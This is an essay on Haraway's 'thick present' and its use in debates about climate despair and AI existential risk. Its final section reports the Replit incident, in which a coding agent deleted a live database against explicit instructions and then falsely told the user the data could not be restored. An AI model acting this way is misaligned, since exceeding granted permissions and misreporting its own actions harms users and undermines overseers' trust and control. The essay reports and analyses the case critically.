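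In 2019 Haraway told Logic magazine that big solar and wind farms might be better than fracking in California, "but only maybe", because of the mining behind them and the desert land they take. Those are good reasons to ask where the minerals come from and where the panels should go, but she gives too little weight to the carbon dioxide emissions that the panels avoid.

### The argument against "game over"

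Haraway takes despair more seriously because people she respects express it, including scientists who work hard to protect other creatures. She does not set her reply out formally, but it has four steps:

1. The dangers are real and severe.
2. Nobody knows enough to conclude that all is lost.
3. People who say that all is lost discourage others from trying.
4. If enough people stop trying, the prediction helps to make itself true.

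Haraway accepts the first step, writing that the attitude "makes a great deal of sense" during a mass extinction. The second step is a strong reply to sweeping claims, because three degrees of warming would be much worse than two, so there is no single moment after which effort is useless. It is weaker for particular losses, because people cannot save a bird species that is already extinct. Haraway asks them to mourn it.

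Iveson draws attention to a related point in chapter 3. For many peoples, genocide and the ruin of their homelands began decades or centuries ago and have not stopped, and the survivors have had to go on living. This counts against treating catastrophe as a single, final event in the future.

The third step rests on what Haraway has seen among colleagues and students. She says the "game over" attitude "can and does discourage others", but that the cynical scientists themselves keep working "with tenacious energy and skill". So the belief does not always stop the person who holds it, and her argument depends on its effect on listeners, which can be tested.

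### Evidence on gloomy messages

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven treatments or to a control group, which read a literary passage. One treatment aimed to arouse negative emotions about climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. They also offered a tedious number-checking task in which each completed page, up to eight, paid for planting a real tree.

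The negative treatment increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other treatment. But people who received it did less of the tree-planting task than the control group. Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, it also appeared to reduce support for climate policies.

These results give Haraway's third step mixed support. The drop in tree planting fits her fear that gloom discourages effort, but the treatments that reduced planting were also the longest, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained. The sharing result points the other way, since gloom made people more willing to share the fact that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60 per cent.

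More importantly, none of the eleven treatments told people that it was too late. Haraway's claim is about the message that nothing can be done, which is different from the message that the situation is terrible. A proper test would give two groups the same alarming facts, tell only one group that the outcome is settled, and compare how much work each group does.

A newer comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their own carbon footprint did not change what they did. This is reason to doubt that bad news alone motivates people, but it doesn't test fatalism either, so Haraway's third step remains plausible but unproven.

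The treatment that most increased support for climate policies is awkward for Haraway because it asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation. It raised support by only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and it also reduced tree planting. Still, it worked on almost everyone from sceptics to believers, so thinking about the future can make people take the present more seriously.

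### Neither hope nor despair

Haraway also refuses hope. She writes that people who are alone with their own expertise know "both too much and too little", and so give in to despair or to hope, "and neither is a sensible attitude". Both are focused on how things will turn out, and neither helps anyone learn to work with the people and creatures around them. She thinks some experts despair because they believe work matters only if it succeeds. In her view, caring for a dying forest can be worthwhile even if it dies.

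Haraway rejects hope as an assurance that things will come right, but she can't mean to reject hope in every sense. Her discussion of the Anthropocene begins with a fire that officials in Alberta set on purpose in 2009, and she writes that "the hope is" that it will help the forest recover. She also says that living well with other creatures remains possible, "just barely". Anyone who acts to improve something needs the more ordinary kind of hope, the belief that the effort might work.

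For a similar reason, Haraway writes of "urgencies" rather than "emergencies", which to her suggests "something approaching apocalypse". An emergency has a deadline, after which people are either safe or lost, while an urgency can last for generations. She draws on Thom van Dooren, who describes extinction as a slow unravelling that begins long before the last animal dies. The distinction is helpful as long as nobody takes it to mean there are no deadlines, since Haraway herself warns that ecosystems can suddenly "flip out" after too much damage.

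Haraway calls the time in which this work happens the "thick present". She contrasts it with the present as a "vanishing pivot" between a terrible or perfect past and a future that brings doom or salvation. One of her examples is a pigeon loft in Batman Park, Melbourne, with two hundred nesting boxes, where people replace the pigeons' eggs with artificial ones to limit their numbers. The pigeons came with European settlers, who turned the wetlands there into a sewage dump and a rail yard. In 1835 John Batman claimed to have bought 600,000 acres from Wurundjeri elders for goods such as blankets, knives and flour. Haraway says the loft cannot undo any of this. But people who look after it can remember how the birds and the city came to be there while they work on what happens next.

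This differs from optimism and pessimism because it involves no overall forecast, so an optimist and a pessimist could both help with the loft. It also differs from indifference to the future. Haraway wants living things to continue, lists indifference among the results of the futurism she opposes, and ends the book with a story that runs to 2425.

### Does the stance rule out prevention?

The book's opening paragraph seems to go further. Haraway writes that in urgent times many people "are tempted" to make an imagined future safe, for example by "stopping something from happening that looms in the future". She adds that people must learn to be "truly present", and later says that the book argues for "eschewing futurism". If she literally means that prevention is a temptation to resist, her position is untenable, because people vaccinate children, build sea walls and cut emissions to stop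 things from happening.

Her next sentence supports a more charitable reading. She writes only that staying with the trouble "does not require" such a relationship to the future, which is weaker than forbidding it. The same list includes "clearing away the present and the past" for the sake of coming generations, which suggests that she objects to sacrificing what exists now to an imagined future.

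The rest of the book supports this reading. Haraway writes approvingly of the fire that officials in Alberta lit partly to create a barrier against later fires. The Melbourne loft prevents pigeons from hatching. She criticises people who refuse to face "onrushing catastrophe in time", and she hopes for a smaller human population centuries from now. In 2019 she told Logic that people concerned about climate change have to join with allies "to block" those who are destroying the earth, and she praised the protesters who had tried to stop the Dakota Access oil pipeline.

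The charitable reading is therefore the better one, though Haraway could have avoided the problem with one more sentence. That reading leaves her without a rule for how much people should give up now to prevent harm later. It also works best for dangers that have already done damage somewhere, because people can start with that damage. An asteroid on course for the earth would have harmed nobody yet, so to prepare for it, people would have to decide what matters now based on an imagined future, which is what she means by futurism.

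## How the stance is used in arguments about AI and existential risk

In a January 2026 interview, Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), Haraway discussed artificial intelligence much as she had discussed energy and geoengineering. She refused to oppose technology as such and asked what it does to particular places. She recalled first encountering digital systems in Honolulu in the early 1970s, when she had her first teaching job and the US military was turning the Pacific into "a theater of electronic war". Even so, she never thought the answer was to return to nature. She was just as unsympathetic to people who hope to escape history in "some kind of techno apocalypse", and she regards both wishes as barely disguised religion.

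Haraway used "techno apocalypse" to mean a blissful way out, not machines killing everyone. She did not discuss in the interview whether AI could cause human extinction. When Flanders asked which of today's stories was the most dangerous, Haraway chose authoritarianism and its division of the world into friends and enemies.

Haraway's complaints about AI concern the present. She told listeners to look at what building data centers does to the land and at how much energy the centers need. She also said that a new "Cyborg Manifesto" would have to deal with "the Open AI world" and with "monocultures of the mind". The second phrase is the title of a 1993 book by the environmentalist Vandana Shiva, and it extends Haraway's account of single-crop plantations to ways of thinking. She uses it to mean flattened, instrumental thinking in which people repeat themselves. Her main example was the Trump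 administration replacing professionals with obedient functionaries, which has little to do with AI. She then added that algorithms built from databases "give us this world rather than the world we need". This may be right, but she offered no evidence.

Flanders ended by asking what people in the future would say about people now. Haraway hoped they would be amazed at how stupid we were, because they had solved the problems. She then said she was "not very sympathetic to thinking about the future", since making the present livable gives the best chance of livable futures. This repeats her argument for the thick present, and a threat such as an asteroid is still a problem for that argument.

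### Who actually draws on the book

Several critics of predictions about AI sound like Haraway, but the influence of *Staying with the Trouble* on them is easy to overstate. The word "alignment" in chapter 2, for example, could wrongly suggest a connection. Haraway uses it in discussing how Bruno Latour takes sides in politics, whereas AI researchers use it for getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend.

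*Sapience + Care*, an essay on posthuman politics, quotes the book and treats Haraway's resistance to posthumanism as partly a criticism of futures in which "Man" carries on with a few alterations. That criticism could easily extend to plans to upgrade people with AI, but it isn't an argument about extinction. The anthropologist Dawn Nafus also cites the book in an essay about how much attention scholars pay to AI.

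Other writers use Haraway's earlier work. In *The End of Man*, the media theorist Joanna Zylinska draws on Haraway for the idea that relations come before separate individuals. Zylinska's bibliography lists "Situated Knowledges" and *The Companion Species Manifesto* but not *Staying with the Trouble*, although she includes "Chthulucene" in her list of rival names for the Anthropocene.

*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of Schuster and Woods's *Calamity Theory* (2021), comes closest to Haraway's wording, though it doesn't name her. Schuster and Woods want people to improve how they live and die together "without veering toward either salvation or apocalypse". They draw on existentialist philosophy and on Deborah Bird Rose, the anthropologist from whom Haraway took the term "double death". Rose's "ecological existentialism" offers no promise of outside rescue and locates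 meaning in ties among species on a hazardous earth.

In Cybernetic Forests' *We Need To Come Back From The Future*, Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, starts instead from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and doesn't mention Haraway either. *Between Futurology and Extinction* (Baker and Cerrato, 2023) begins with the philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose worry was nearly the reverse of hers. Heidegger thought that people who calculate the future turn it into "nothing but an extended present", whereas Haraway worries that people let the future take over the present. A critic could hold both views.

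### Doom and salvation as one story

These writers argue that predictions of AI doom and AI salvation have the same form: one coming event will settle everything, and a few exceptional people can steer it. They also argue that both kinds of prediction distract from harm that is happening now.

Zylinska argues from the Book of Revelation, in which the world's destruction leads to a New Jerusalem. She finds the same plot in two proposed escapes from a ruined planet, upgrading humans with AI and moving them elsewhere. In 2016 Elon Musk told a congress in Mexico that humanity could either stay on earth and eventually go extinct or become "a multi-planetary species". He planned to begin colonising Mars in 2022, which did not happen, and to have a million people there within forty to a hundred years.

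In *The End of Man, One More Time*, Zylinska (2018) links climate change and species extinction to the fear that AI will replace people. She thinks talk of androids and upgrades is partly a response to those two crises, though perhaps not a conscious one. As an alternative, she proposes a "feminist counterapocalypse" in which people accept insecurity as the ordinary condition of life and ask how they can live together in it. Her model is Anna Tsing's study of people who pick matsutake mushrooms in the damaged forests of Oregon. Like Haraway, Zylinska says she opposes many technical solutions but not technology itself.

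Schuster and Woods criticise the definition of existential risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002. Bostrom counted anything that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life", a criterion that excludes a genocide if intelligent life as a whole survives it. He also counted anything that would permanently and drastically limit that life's potential, so a world in which people lived comfortably but never developed much further could count as a catastrophe. In CAPAS's *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, Schuster calls the definition callous towards the victims of mass violence and says that Bostrom's thinking favours spectacular disasters with "remedies of technological salvation".

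In The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Schuster and Woods describe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as "both the goal and the problem". Bostrom fears that it could destroy humanity, but they read him as also considering it too promising not to build.

This is a good criticism of Bostrom, and it identifies a real technofix, which is some people's hope that a superintelligence will repair the climate, cure diseases and settle philosophical problems. Haraway's objection to waiting for an unspecified invention applies to that hope almost word for word, and she adds in her remark about data centers that the waiting uses land and electricity.

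The criticism is weaker against people who fear AI but don't seek technological salvation. Someone can drop the second half of Bostrom's definition, have no interest in upgrading humans, and still think a superintelligence might kill everyone. The resemblance to scripture doesn't settle whether they are right, since nuclear war also fits the plot of Revelation and is a real possibility.

### Whether the warnings amount to "game over"

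Most researchers who study existential risk do so because they think people can reduce it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is about one in six. On The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods apply that figure to AI, but Ord meant it for all the risks together and put AI at about one in ten. Both estimates are alarming, but neither means that it is too late to reduce the risk.

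Even very gloomy writers usually allow that disaster could be avoided. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. Their forecast depends on what people do, whereas the attitude Haraway attacks treats the outcome as settled.

Schuster and Woods themselves give a better example of "game over" from outside the study of existential risk. The philosopher Ray Brassier argues that because the sun will die and matter will eventually disintegrate, extinction has in a sense already cancelled the meaning people find in their lives. Schuster and Woods call his view and that of the risk researchers "almost opposing limit cases". Brassier sees extinction as inevitable, while Ord and Bostrom see it as something to avoid.

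They don't reject prevention either. They take from the philosopher Hans Jonas, a student of Heidegger, the principle that people must not endanger the conditions for humanity's survival on earth. They hesitate over his demand that this hold for all future time, and suggest that political theorists might do better with a span such as a hundred thousand years, which is still far longer than any in *The Camille Stories*. They also admit that their philosophy "alone will not stop natural or human-made catastrophes".

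So the disagreement is largely about means. Schuster and Woods object to pervasive surveillance, which Bostrom and others have considered as a way to stop someone from destroying the world. They doubt it would stop every such person and think it would create new dangers. They would rather rely on consent, shared decisions and perhaps some kind of planetary government that nobody has yet designed. Their alternative is vaguer than the surveillance proposal, but they are right to consider the harm a remedy might do.

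### Do the warnings distract people?

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Shortly afterward, Salvaggio argued that talk of AI killing everyone makes the misery it already causes seem minor. His examples were biased software that courts used in setting bail and facial recognition that led to false accusations against Black men. He also cited a report, since removed from the internet, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rules for future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate existing ones.

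Salvaggio thought this was more than a trick. He suggested that engineers come to believe the story because it makes their work feel important and their compromises feel small. Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, had asked how regulating less would help with "the killing thing". Salvaggio replied that what matters is which things governments regulate, and how.

Salvaggio wrote that AI is obviously no threat to human survival, since otherwise the people who sign letters warning of one would stop developing it. This argument fails. A company can believe that a technology is dangerous and still build it because it expects its rivals to, and many of the people who signed the statement don't build AI. Salvaggio also quotes Wiener's warning from 1964 that a remote danger of extermination may not look like a danger until it is upon us, unless people have made "a very careful study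 of society". The warning counts against him because it is a reason to study remote dangers, yet he ends by leaving the future to philosophers and artists.

In three survey experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

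This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It bears less on Salvaggio's version, which is mostly about officials. He quotes the researcher Caroline Sinders, who objected that the White House was meeting only with industry. A minister has a limited number of meetings and a foundation has a limited budget, so officials and funders could run short of attention even if readers of headlines don't. Testing that would require comparing what legislators and funders did before and after the warnings became prominent.

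Torben Swoboda and colleagues noted in a 2025 paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, that critics had made the distraction argument mostly in the popular press, and they set out to reconstruct it more carefully. For the argument to succeed, critics have to show that the attention would have done more good where it was, not just that it moved. Firefighters who leave a small fire for a large one, for example, aren't distracted. Whether the attention would have done more good depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, so the argument can't replace an estimate of the danger.

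### Nafus on which trouble to stay with

Nafus (2026), in *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, applies the charge of distraction to the critics of AI. At the Seattle meeting of 4S, an international society of scholars who study science and technology, she counted 329 of 1,389 presentations and other events (24 per cent) as plainly about AI. She found it remarkable that so many colleagues "choose to stay with this trouble". She takes from Haraway the idea that it matters what people think with, and asks how devoting a quarter of its thinking to AI affects the field.

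Nafus worked in an AI lab at Intel, where every research question had to involve machine learning. She thinks something similar is happening in universities, because funders and employers have decided in advance that AI matters. She compares the field to a plant that has filled its pot with roots and begun to strangle itself, an image similar to Haraway's monocultures. She advises researchers to ask whether each topic needs their analysis as scholars or their opposition as citizens. She suggests that some harmful uses of AI should be fought, and that researchers would learn little from studying them.

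She did the count by hand, mostly from titles, and left out talks on robotics, social media and data in general, so the true share may be higher. Her own talk is among the 329. But she has no figures for earlier years and no list of the topics that AI displaced, so the cost named in her title is a reasonable guess. Whether a quarter is too much also depends on how much AI is changing the world. Nafus underrates AI when she says critics have credibly described many aspects of it as a con.

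Still, Nafus has found a gap in Haraway's position. No one can stay with every trouble, and Nafus shows that staying with one means leaving another, even when the work is careful and critical. Haraway says that people should side with some ways of living against others, but she gives no method for choosing between a coral reef and a data center. Her own choice in 2026 was mainly to train as a legal observer and help protect immigrants in her town.

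### O'Gieblyn on blurred boundaries

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn makes a different complaint in *Donna Haraway’s Utopian Promise*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. She writes about "A Cyborg Manifesto" and doesn't name *Staying with the Trouble*, but her criticism also applies to it. In 1985 Haraway invited feminists to enjoy the confusion of boundaries between people and machines. O'Gieblyn argues that generative AI has made the boundary practically invisible, so nobody can playfully cross it. She thinks the right monster for the present is the wraith, a ghostly double of a living person.

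O'Gieblyn's main example is sexual deepfakes, AI-made images or videos that show real people in sexual scenes without their consent. Victims need a firm line between real and fake, and between consent and its absence. She observes that the most visible feminist response to AI has been to draw such lines in law, which seems to go against Haraway's advice. She also thinks the manifesto's "joint kinship" with machines sounds like corporate advertising, at a time when companies are selling chatbots to women whose jobs the same tools may replace.

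This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to extend "making kin" to AI. Haraway has a partial answer, because kinship in her later work brings obligations, and she told Flanders that people must reject the world that algorithms give them. But O'Gieblyn says that Haraway offered few concrete suggestions for turning these technologies to feminist ends, either in the manifesto or afterwards. A law that gets a deepfake taken down helps the victim more than a new figure for thinking about it.

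O'Gieblyn still values the manifesto as a story that widens what people can imagine. She contrasts it with machine learning, which draws on old data and, in her view, can only recast the past. That claim is too strong, because AI systems trained on old material have proved new theorems. Her narrower worry, that writing tools steer people towards ready-made phrases and familiar solutions, doesn't depend on that claim.

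### Whether the danger is only speculative

In 2023 Salvaggio wrote that AI "slipping out of our control" was not "yet remotely possible". An incident in July 2025 undermines that claim. The software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. By his public account, he had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced new safeguards.

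Nobody died, and the step from a deleted database to human extinction is still speculative. A critic could also fairly say that people caused the trouble by giving the agent access to live data. But the agent acted against clear instructions, which is the kind of failure researchers had warned about, and the case shows that AI systems can do this in the real world.

The incident also makes Haraway's stance a better fit for AI than for an asteroid, because AI has already done damage that people can respond to. Haraway takes from Isabelle Stengers the principle that people should decide in the presence of those who will bear the consequences, but the people whose records were in the database had no say in the experiment. Someone following Haraway would ask who had to clean up, what Replit owed them, and who should have a voice before anyone gives such an agent live records again. Answering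 those questions doesn't require a forecast, but deciding whether a company should build a much more capable model does, because the worst harm it might do would come too late for anyone to learn from.
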